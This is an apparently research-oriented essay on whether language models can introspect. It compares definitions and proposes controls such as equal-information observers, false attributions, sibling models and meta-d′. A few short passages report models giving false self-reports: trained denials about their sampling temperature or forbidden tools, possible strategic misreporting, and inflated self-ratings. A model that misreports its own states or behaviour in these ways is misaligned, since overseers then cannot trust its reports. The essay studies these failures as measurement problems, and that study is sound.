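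The prompt can change who a model's "I" refers to. A model may gamble when playing Macbeth and describe itself as cautious when answering as an AI assistant, and each could be typical of its role. Researchers who measure a model's willingness to take risks under one prompt and ask about it under another may be comparing two characters. People also behave differently at work and at home, but a single sentence does not usually change who is speaking.

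Finally, training can teach a model to deny things about itself. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually answered that it had none, which was false. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of forbidden tools, questions about any named model always produced denials, but answers about AI agents in general varied with the situation. So a denial can hide general knowledge about AI behaviour, and perhaps self-knowledge too.

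Blandfort and Pawar looked for hidden knowledge using a method from surveys on sensitive topics. They asked models *how many* statements on a list were true, so that a model could answer without admitting to a particular one. Where direct questions had failed, this method revealed nothing more, which counts against concealment. They caution that their tests cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

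### Can a copy of the model be its outside observer?

An observer comparison works best when the observer differs from the subject only in lacking the state in question. The usefulness of a copy of the model with the same weights depends on what researchers give it, even though such a copy seems ideal.

If the copy receives exactly the same text, it calculates the same activations and assigns the same probabilities to each answer, apart from tiny rounding differences. It is therefore not an outsider, and the comparison must end in a tie even if the model has perfect access to its own state, because the copy has the same access to an identical state.

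Researchers can instead show the copy the text as something another model wrote. Song and colleagues did this in a test of whether models could judge sampling temperature. Each model judged the temperature used for its own sentence immediately after writing it. Models also judged sentences attributed to an unnamed language model, some of which they had written themselves. They did no better when judging a sentence immediately after writing it. As with the near-copies in the grammar experiments, this tie is hard to interpret, because the copy may be using information about itself to judge the text.

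Comparing a model with a copy of itself is most useful when researchers change the original's activations and leave the copy's alone. The two then share the same text, theories and ability to simulate, but only the original has the altered state. Lindsey's trials without an injection in effect provided such copies, and Claude Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect an injected thought in those trials. When researchers plant a disposition through fine-tuning, the equivalent of the copy is the model before fine-tuning. They can also let that earlier model read the training examples, which makes it a stronger comparison than an observer who knows nothing about them.

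The identical copy also creates a problem for Song and colleagues' definition of introspection. They require that a process give the model more reliable information about its states than a third party with no special knowledge could get with the same amount of computation or less. If a copy counts as a third party, no model could introspect on a state that its weights and text fully determine, because the copy could always do as well with the same computation. Song and colleagues mention simulations of a system only to say that faster hardware does not reduce the amount of computation needed.

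Nobody would apply the same reasoning to people and conclude that a hungry woman lacks access to her own hunger, just because a perfect duplicate of her would also be hungry and give a report that is true of her too. The definition works better if a third party has to learn about the model from its text or behaviour, rather than by being in the same state.

### Can a model look back on an earlier step?

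A person asked about a thought from two minutes ago may have forgotten it. A language model normally stores information from the activations for each earlier token in a key–value cache, which it uses when processing later tokens. So it can, in a sense, look back on an earlier step, and the stored information does not degrade over time.

The record in the cache is less private than it sounds, because the model or an identical copy can recalculate it from the text if an operator deletes it. The cache also cannot contain a choice that the model never made, as with the secret numbers in Shkolnikov's experiment.

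A language model is also limited in how it can use its earlier computation. It processes each token through a series of layers, and at any given layer it can draw only on what it had computed for earlier tokens by that same layer. Results that appeared near the last layer for an earlier token therefore become available only near the last layer for the current one, when little processing remains to put them into words. The model can get around this only by writing something down and continuing from that text.

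An injection leaves a trace in the cache but not in the text. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" before the planted word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. The injection had ended by the time the model judged the word, so the effect must have reached the judgment through the cache. If researchers deleted the cache and recomputed it from the text without the injection, the effect should disappear.

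Sampling temperature affects only how the system picks a word from the probabilities the model has calculated, so the setting itself never appears in the activations. The cache may still hold information about which words the model expected, and a series of unexpected words would suggest a high temperature. The models that Song and colleagues tested could have used this information when they judged a sentence they had just written, but their accuracy was no better than chance.

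Looking back on a mental state could still count as introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if introspection works by detecting a mental state, a brief delay is natural, so people would generally be introspecting on states that have just passed. Comșa and Shanahan worry about delays in language models because different instances of a model may have produced the earlier turns of a conversation. They therefore asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single reply. But if the same weights process the same text, a break between turns doesn't change the activations. It matters more whether the model wrote the earlier text.

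### Carruthers and the human standard

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which you can recognise without watching yourself eat. Many discussions of AI introspection assume that people know their own thoughts in the same way. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues instead that people learn what they believe, want or intend through *mindreading*, the same capacity they use to understand others. He makes an exception for perceptions and mental images, which he says people can introspect.

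On this view, someone who hears herself silently say "I'll leave now" has to interpret the sentence as a decision, just as she would if a friend said it aloud. She has more to interpret than an outsider does, because nobody else hears her inner speech. The review of Carruthers's 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the idea to Gilbert Ryle, who held that people find out about themselves in principle as they find out about others, but with a different supply of evidence.

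If Carruthers is right, inference plays a larger part in human self-knowledge than even Nisbett and Wilson claimed, since they thought people had private access to their plans. A model that infers its own attitudes would then be doing much as people do. Its written reasoning would be the closest counterpart to inner speech, except that people can often read it.

Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, reply that people who confabulate typically have little confidence in what they say, whereas people who seem to introspect are confident. Choice blindness fits this reply poorly, because raters found no difference in certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices, and Rebouillat and colleagues found that people could be highly confident in incorrect reports. These findings weaken the objection but don't establish that all knowledge of one's own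 attitudes is interpretive. In the study of home choices by Morris and colleagues, for example, people reported the weights behind their own choices more accurately than observers did. Carruthers can attribute this advantage to inner speech and imagery that were unavailable to the observers, but direct access would also explain it.

### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan's definition fits a view like Carruthers's. They call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. When Gemini correctly judges its temperature from its own sentence, its report meets this definition because the temperature affects the sentence's style, which leads to the answer. Song and colleagues reject this as introspection because an outside evaluator could infer the temperature from the same sentence, so the model's report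 would have no special practical value.

Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough for introspection in their strong sense. A model that classifies a film review as negative uses its internal states, but we would not say that it introspects on them. To introspect, the model must also represent something about those states, such as the fact that it guessed an answer. They compare this to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of its own values as well as use them.

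Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, doubts that a language model contains a subject that could introspect. She argues that introspection takes time and so needs a subject that persists, with the right psychological connections between its earlier and later states. In her view, a chat history is only an external record. A model playing an introspective character is like the author of a fictional diary, whose entries can be detailed even though the character doesn't exist.

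This argument seems strongest for claims about a continuing self. It is weaker against a report of a disposition stored in the weights, which persist between conversations. The cache also connects one step of a conversation to the next in a way that a diary's text does not. Zakharova accepts that some readers will think even a momentary subject could introspect, and offers a second argument for them.

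That argument concerns mistakes about whose state it is. Someone who feels hungry may be wrong about the feeling, but it makes no sense for her to ask whether she is the one who feels it. The question does make sense for a model that judges temperature from a sentence, because another model might have written the sentence. The objection applies less clearly to concept injection, where the text contains no evidence of the state. But Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers, models with an injection were as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that they had. This is the reverse of the mistake Zakharova describes, but it suggests that the signal the models detect does not reliably indicate which model it belongs to.

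### Which conclusions depend on the definition

The definitions give different verdicts on the same experiments:

| Case | Comșa and Shanahan: causal link | Song and colleagues: advantage over an equally cheap outsider | Singh and colleagues: represents its own states | Zakharova: lasting subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging temperature from its own sentence | Yes, if correct | No | No | No |
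| Predicting a reply by silently working it out | Yes, if correct | Yes, if outsiders do worse | No | No |
| Reporting a planted taste for risk | Yes, if the taste causes the answer | Doubtful | Not shown | No |
| Detecting an injection | Yes, if correct | Yes | Not shown | No |

The model's report of its planted taste for risk is a doubtful case of introspection under Song and colleagues' definition, because an outsider could offer the model a gamble instead of asking about its attitude. Offering the gamble takes about as much computation, and if the disposition is strong, a single choice reveals it. Even the reports of the random weights are not a clear case, because by the earlier rough calculation, an outsider who watched ten choices could estimate the weights at least as well as Plunkett and colleagues could by averaging ten of a model's self-reports.

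Whether a model introspects depends heavily on the definition, and so does any inference from introspection to consciousness. Comșa and Shanahan define introspection so that it does not imply consciousness. But researchers do not need to agree on a definition to measure whether a report is accurate, whether it changes with the state it describes, and whether it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Even if Zakharova is right that models have no lasting subject, a model's accurate warning that it tends to take risks is just as useful to its developer.

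Calling a self-report "inference" doesn't settle whether it is introspection. Carruthers holds that people know their own attitudes by inference, and Comșa and Shanahan hold that a report can be both inferred and introspective. The argument's conclusion is clearer if stated this way: a model's self-report deserves no more weight than an outsider's inference from the same evidence, until a control shows that the report contains more information than that inference does.

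## Which controls to borrow and how to adapt them

Psychologists devised some of the controls below for experiments on people. Others require training the subject or rerunning it from the same starting point, which researchers can do only with models.

| Control | What it excludes | How to run it on a model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer with equal information | Accuracy that anyone with the same text and records could reach | Give another model, or a simple classifier, everything the model has; score both against the same behaviour | The observer may reason less well, or resemble the model too closely to be an outsider |
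| Generic-subject question | A correct theory of AI assistants in general | Change only the subject, from "you" to "a typical AI assistant" | The model may consult itself to answer about others |
| Arbitrary planted disposition | Guessing from common sense | Draw the direction or weights at random, train on choices only, check that the choices follow | Recall of something learned from the choices |
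| Report elicited apart from behaviour | Self-perception | Use a fresh context, with saved memories and written reasoning off | Recall, self-simulation and direct access |
| False attribution | Reading a correct record of the choice | Edit the transcript to show a plausible choice the model did not make, then ask neutrally which it made | The model may simply choose again, or defer to the record |
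| Truth from rerunning the same model | Errors caused by averaging over different subjects | Change one fact, run the choice again and see whether it changes | How the model arrived at its report |
| Re-measurement after training | A report that fits only the old behaviour | Repeat every behavioural test on the trained model | Whether report and behaviour have a common source |

A model that recalls a fact it picked up while learning to choose would pass the generic-subject, random-planting and fresh-context controls. Researchers therefore have to combine controls based on which explanation they want to rule out.

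Failed self-reports need checking too. Blandfort and Pawar list eight places where a self-prediction can go wrong, from the wording of the question to the scoring of the behaviour. Their models gave much the same answers when asked again (reliability of 0.8 to 0.95), so random variation in the answers does not explain the poor results. Some models rated themselves strongest at resisting users in the situations where they gave in. Similarly, Atkinson and colleagues found that two smaller Qwen models learned to choose well but gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices.

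A reliably negative correlation means the report contains information about the behaviour, although anyone who believed the report would be misled. Researchers can check for this by learning the direction of the correlation from some conditions and applying it to others. When Blandfort and Pawar did so, the score for one kind of question about giving in to users improved from 0.23 to 0.35, but most of their methods scored slightly worse overall.

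### Giving the observer the same information

A model can look self-aware merely because the observer it is compared with has less information. That observer can be a simple classifier, as Singh and colleagues showed when they re-examined an experiment on conflicting beliefs. In the experiment, models had to predict how strongly their own processing favoured a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. For Llama 3 70B, a classifier that received only an initial encoding of names such as "France" and "Rome" chose the right one of three categories in 50% of cases, compared with 46% for the model itself. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 57% and 48%.

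The comparison was not quite equal, because Singh and colleagues trained the classifier on up to 450 examples, whereas the models were given 30. That difference alone could give the classifier an advantage. But its success shows that much of the answer could be inferred from the names, so the models' scores are not evidence of privileged access.

Observers may also know more than the model to begin with, or be better at reading records. One remedy is to compare how much the model and the observer each improve when given the same record. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, models' predictions of their own behaviour improved by 0.13 on average when they saw their own record, while other models' predictions improved by 0.24 when they read such records.

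If the model and the observer tie, the conclusion depends on how large an advantage the experiment could have detected. Researchers should decide beforehand what size of advantage would matter. Blandfort and Pawar chose a correlation difference of 0.05, a fifth of their best questioning method's score, and noted that a sample of six models was barely large enough to detect a difference that small.

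### The claim that this research has no observers

A forum post of August 2026 argued that research on introspection in language models had dropped Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers. Its author retrieved 101 posts under one forum's introspection tag, 22 of them about language models. According to the post, none of those 22 addressed how well an outsider would have done.

That may be true of the tag, but not of the research as a whole. In 2024, Binder and colleagues had trained a rival model to predict Llama, and in 2025, Song and colleagues had compared models with their near-copies. Plunkett and colleagues had used untrained models, in effect observers with no information about the planted weights. Blandfort and Pawar's study, which has the widest set of observers so far, appeared a month after the post.

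The post also proposed an experiment, which nobody had yet run. An AI system with a memory that lasts between sessions would predict its own future choices, such as whether it will decline a request. Researchers would then hide these predictions from the system. Outside observers, who would receive more of the system's history than it keeps, would predict the same choices. Later, the researchers would put the system in those situations and subtract the observers' accuracy from the system's.

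Several parts of this test are worth adopting. Hiding the predictions from the system prevents it from making them come true, and giving observers the fuller record makes the test hard for the system to pass. Reporting both accuracies along with their difference, as proposed in the post, helps to interpret a tie.

The delay is of limited use with a model. If the model has no saved memory, a fresh context next week is the same as a fresh context now, because its weights have not changed. If it does have a memory, the delay adds only stored notes, which an observer can also read. The same model should therefore also serve as an observer, with the notes presented as another system's. Otherwise, an advantage for the self-reporting model might show only that it reasons better than the other observers.

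The post argues that predicting a future choice requires a self-model, because no activation of that choice exists yet. But the system could instead simulate itself by silently making the choice now and reporting the result. A positive difference would therefore be evidence of privileged access, but it wouldn't show that the system has a standing description of itself.

### Finding out what is true

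*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) measured what drives models' choices by changing one fact and rerunning the choice. In its hospital setting, the options differed on attributes such as threat reduction and service continuity. The researchers set one attribute to "Medium" for both options. Depending on the attribute, this changed 9 to 24% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 17 to 43% of the attributes it gave as reasons. They concluded that the reported reasons were less stable than the way the model chose.

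Unstable reasons can still be accurate, however. Suppose a model says it picked an option for its threat reduction, and this is true. Once both options are equal on that attribute, the model has to give a different reason to stay accurate, even if it still picks the same option. A better test is whether equalising the attribute a model names changes its choice more often than equalising one it doesn't name.

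Reruns also differ for reasons unrelated to what is being tested. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes a useful baseline for this problem. In its Second Chance Game, a model sees a multiple-choice question it answered earlier, without its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. A model that can work out its earlier answer should avoid repeating it. But a new prompt can change an answer by itself, so the researchers also ran a neutral version, in which the model was told that its first response "was lost in transmission". They counted only how many more answers changed when the model was told it had been wrong.

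Several models, all from 2025 or earlier, did change their answers more often. To test whether they were switching at random or picking implausible options, the researchers checked which answers they switched to. The four models with available probabilities switched to their original second choice in 44 to 73% of changed answers, compared with about a third expected from random switching. Two of these models became less certain in the game than at first, which fits a strategy of adding noise. Self-simulation is the more likely explanation for the other two.

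Tests that use false attributions also need baselines. Wu included conversations that attributed the choice correctly and applied no pressure. Models accepted a false attribution more readily when their first preference was weak. Two models could therefore get different results because one has weaker preferences, even if they recognise their own choices equally well. Kumaran and colleagues avoided a related problem by keeping the displayed answer the same and changing only whose it was.

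Even with good reruns, the scoring can be wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. But the program that marked their answers missed correct ones inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of the answers that people judged correct from one model and 26% from another. After he corrected the marking, the model that had ranked first of four for informative confidence fell to third, and the perfect inverse relation between accuracy and informative confidence disappeared.

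### Confidence and meta-d′

A model that predicts its own choices can also rate its confidence in each prediction. Cacioli uses an example to show why average confidence is a poor guide to whether these ratings are useful. One model always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Another is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first model is perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's ratings help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

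Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy depends partly on how freely someone gives high ratings. A modest person who calls every answer a guess will show no correlation, even if she could tell her good answers from her bad ones. Most measures of how well confidence tracks accuracy also rise when the task gets easier.

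Meta-d′ comes from signal detection theory, which measures how well someone distinguishes two states. The basic measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a model predicts "I will gamble" in 84% of the cases where it does gamble and in 16% of those where it does not. Its d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Researchers then proceed as follows:

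1. They count how often the model gave each level of confidence when it was right and when it was wrong.
2. They calculate what d′ an ideal observer would need to produce those confidence ratings, if its confidence used all the evidence behind its decisions. This value is meta-d′.
3. They divide meta-d′ by d′.

If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.7. In Fleming and Lau's terms, 30% of the evidence available for the decision did not reach the confidence rating.

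The ratio is most useful when the models being compared differ in accuracy. If training on self-reports makes a model better at predicting its choices, its confidence will probably also separate right from wrong predictions better, simply because it has more evidence. But if the ratio stays the same, the model has not become better at judging its own predictions.

Meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, so it does not suit reports of rates or weights. It also does not suit open-ended questions. In earlier versions of his study, Cacioli had treated "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. He now divides the information that confidence provides about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

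I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

This measure is 0 when confidence is uninformative, and it ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 for four small models. But Cacioli derived confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their words, so these figures do not show how well the models could report their confidence.

The ratio also poses practical difficulties. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* notes that it can exceed 1 if a person uses extra information after choosing. A model could do this by writing some reasoning between its prediction and its rating. In the same study, 45 of 65 participants had no responses in at least one of the 24 combinations of stimulus, response and rating, so the empty combinations had to be filled in for the calculation. Models may leave more combinations empty, because their ratings may cluster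 on a few values. Cacioli cites research in which over 78% of models' stated confidences fell on three round numbers.

An observer is also still needed when the ratio is good, because a model could base its confidence on how hard the question looks. The Delegate Game, also from *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, lets a model answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly in an earlier test was at most 0.32. Part of this correlation may come from visible cues such as the question's length, so the researchers used a regression to control for several of them. Asking another model to rate its confidence that the first will answer correctly would be a more general check.

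### A design for transferred self-reports

The following design tests whether a model can describe a new disposition after practice at describing others:

1. Invent 60 kinds of choice in which common sense favours neither side, such as whether to buy from a supplier north or south of the customer. Toss a coin to set the direction of each preference.
2. Train a model on the choices alone until it follows all 60 preferences.
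3. Train it to report 50 of them, and keep the other ten out of the report training.
4. Train a sibling from the same starting model, with the same data in the same order, except that the choices for the ten untrained reports go the other way.
5. When all training is over, measure both models' choices again.
6. In fresh contexts and without written reasoning, ask each model about the ten preferences.
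7. Repeat the procedure with new coin tosses, to obtain several pairs of siblings.

A pair succeeds on a preference only if *both* models describe their own choices correctly. Suppose neither has any information about its preference, and each answers "north" with probability *q*. The chance that the northern model says "north" and the southern one says "south" is q(1 − q), which is at most a quarter. If the guesses are independent across the ten preferences, a pair would succeed on six or more at most about 2% of the time. A pair that answers from a fixed theory never succeeds, because both models give the same answer.

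Training on self-reports may teach the model only how to use the answer format. To check, researchers can train another sibling on the same questions with the 50 correct answers shuffled. If it reports the ten new preferences as well as the model trained on the correct answers, the accuracy of the training answers made no difference.

Four further tests help to separate the five routes. In the *generic-subject question*, researchers ask the model which supplier AI assistants usually pick. For the *false log*, they give the model a record of ten choices opposite to those it would make, labelled as its own, in its context. For the *misleading example*, they include in the question a specific pair of suppliers from which the model picks the southern one, because another planted preference overrides its usual preference for the northern one. For the *reversed choice*, they add a vector to the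 model's activations that makes it choose as its sibling does, without further training.

| Route | Opposite siblings | Generic-subject question | False log | Misleading example | Reversed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-based report | Same answer | Same as about itself | No change | No change | No change |
| Self-perception | No basis for an answer | No basis | Follows the log | No basis | No basis |
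| Recall | Opposite answers | Ignores the planting | No change | No change | No change |
| Self-simulation | Opposite answers | May follow the planting | Changes if the choice does | Follows the example | Reverses |
| Direct access | Opposite answers | Ignores the planting | Changes if the disposition does | No change | Reverses |

These predictions assume that a report comes from a single route, but a real model may mix several. The false log may also change the model's choices, because a model may continue a pattern it sees in its context. If it starts buying from southern suppliers after reading the log, its report that it prefers them is true. Researchers therefore have to measure its choices with the log present.

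The false log can separate recall from direct access only if it changes the disposition itself, and even then a changed report could come from reading the log. The reversed choice avoids that problem, but it is the hardest of these tests to interpret. If the report does not change, the model may be recalling a stored description, or the vector may have affected only the act of choosing, as Kocielnik and colleagues found with vectors taken from one game. If the report does change, the vector may simply have made the word "south" more likely, so researchers should check that answers about other preferences and about AI assistants in general stay the same.

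A variant of this design would train the model to report how it differs from others. Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar, training models to predict how many more or fewer times they would answer "yes" than a typical model. Gemma's reports about its demographic bias then improved by 0.40 more than could be explained by Gemma becoming more typical. The gain was 0.11 for Llama, and DeepSeek showed none (−0.04). Removing what models have in common from the training target evidently does not ensure that a model learns about itself.

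### Subtracting what the observer knows

In this design, an observer who has not seen the training choices can only guess, because coin tosses set the preferences. It is different with dispositions that a model already has, since observers often predict those quite well. A partial correlation shows how closely reports track behaviour after allowing for the observer's guesses:

(r_RB − r_RO × r_BO) / √[(1 − r_RO²) × (1 − r_BO²)]

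In an invented example, the report (*R*) correlates 0.60 with the behaviour (*B*), and the observer's guess (*O*) correlates 0.55 with it. If the report and the guess correlate 0.90 with each other, the partial correlation between report and behaviour, controlling for the guess, is about 0.29. If they correlate only 0.40, it is about 0.50, because the report contains much more information that the observer lacks. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference, since the report's correlation with the behaviour is 0.05 higher than the guess's in both cases.

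But a partial correlation above zero does not prove self-knowledge. Suppose a model derives its reports entirely from a theory it shares with the observer. The theory correlates 0.60 with behaviour, and the reports correlate 0.90 with the theory. If the observer states the theory exactly, the three correlations are r_RB = 0.54, r_RO = 0.90 and r_BO = 0.60, and the partial correlation is zero, as it should be.

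If the observer's guesses are instead noisy and correlate only 0.70 with the theory, r_RO falls to 0.63 and r_BO to 0.42. The partial correlation rises to 0.39, even though the model still has no private information about itself. Controlling for a noisy guess removes only part of the theory's influence, and the rest looks like private information.

Averaging several observers reduces the problem. With four observers whose errors are independent, the false remainder in this example drops to 0.22, and with ten it drops to 0.12. Averaging does not help if all the observers miss the same part of the theory. Imperfect observers could account for some or all of the small remainders in earlier sections (0.15 for the people studied by Kraut and Lewis and 0.12 for Blandfort and Pawar's models), so those results call for caution.

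Controlling for an observer's guesses can also remove real self-knowledge from the result. If the observer is a near-copy of the model, it may guess well by drawing on its own similar dispositions. It is best to report the result with several observers, from a distantly related model to a close relative.

### Looking for shared computation

In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues proposed a test that does not depend on an observer or even on reading the report. If a report is grounded, they reason, the parts of the model that produce the decision should also help to produce the report. They tested this on the Qwen model that learned to choose for invented characters before it could report their preferences:

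1. They took the model at two stages of training, before and after its reports became accurate.
2. To each stage they added a small adapter, trained on the choices of one new character. They kept 32 pairs in which the adapter on the later stage gave accurate reports and its partner did not.
3. They estimated how much each component of an adapter contributed to the decisions and, separately, to the reports.
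4. They calculated how similar the two patterns of contributions were, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. In the inaccurate models, the components that mattered most for decisions were 11 layers later than those that mattered most for reports. In the accurate models, both were in the same layer.

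Because these contributions are estimates, the researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of that effect.

The similarity score is not yet a test for individual models. Scores varied widely among accurate reporters (a standard deviation of 0.26) and less among inaccurate ones (0.10). If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, a pass mark of 0.3 would admit about 1% of the inaccurate reporters but also reject more than 40% of the accurate ones. A high score is therefore informative, at least in this setting, but a low score is much less so. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some accurate models with low scores may be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer by an unrelated route.

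The main comparison is also confounded by training stage, because every accurate reporter was built on the later stage and every inaccurate one on the earlier stage. Further training might make computations overlap more for reasons unrelated to self-report. A supplementary experiment avoids this problem by comparing characters within a single model.

Even a perfect score would not distinguish direct access from self-simulation. The report question includes two options, such as two hotels, and a model that answered by silently choosing between them would use much the same components as when it chooses openly. A fact stored once and used for both tasks would also produce a high score. The criterion does count against a theory-based report, and against a stored self-description that plays no part in the choice, so it would be a good addition to the design with sibling models, where a failed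 reversal leaves recall hard to establish.

### Human practices that transfer badly

In psychology, 1,000 answers from 1,000 people are 1,000 subjects. If a researcher runs one model 1,000 times, there is still only one subject, however much the answers vary. For a claim about models in general, the uncertainty in an average is roughly

√(variance between models / number of models + variance between runs / total number of runs)

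Suppose models differ from each other with a standard deviation of 0.10, and runs of one model differ with a standard deviation of 0.30. A thousand runs of one model leave an uncertainty of about 0.10 in the estimated average across models, while a hundred runs of each of ten models leave about 0.03. Repeated runs are still useful for studying one model's disposition, because they measure its rate more precisely.

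It is the same mistake, though less obvious, to count rewordings of a question, or one model with reasoning on and off, as separate subjects. Blandfort and Pawar calculate their intervals from combinations of model and evaluation, but each model appears in several combinations and three of the models appear twice, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow. In the design with siblings, the ten preferences within one pair share all their training, so the sample size for a claim about the training method should be the number of pairs.

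Questions about a model's dispositions are usually better asked in a fresh context, whereas psychologists learned to ask people for a report as soon as possible, before they forget. Waiting erases nothing from the model's weights, and a model asked immediately after a choice may infer its disposition from that choice (self-perception). Questions about a passing state are an exception, since the state may be gone once the context changes.

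Interviews after the experiment also work poorly with models. Johansson and colleagues could ask people whether they had noticed a swapped photograph, and surprise at the truth was some evidence that they had not. Asking a model whether it noticed a false attribution gives it a strong hint that there was one, and it may agree out of deference. Researchers can instead make several copies of the conversation up to that point and word the question differently in each. Some copies should contain no false attribution, to show how often the model claims to have noticed one anyway.
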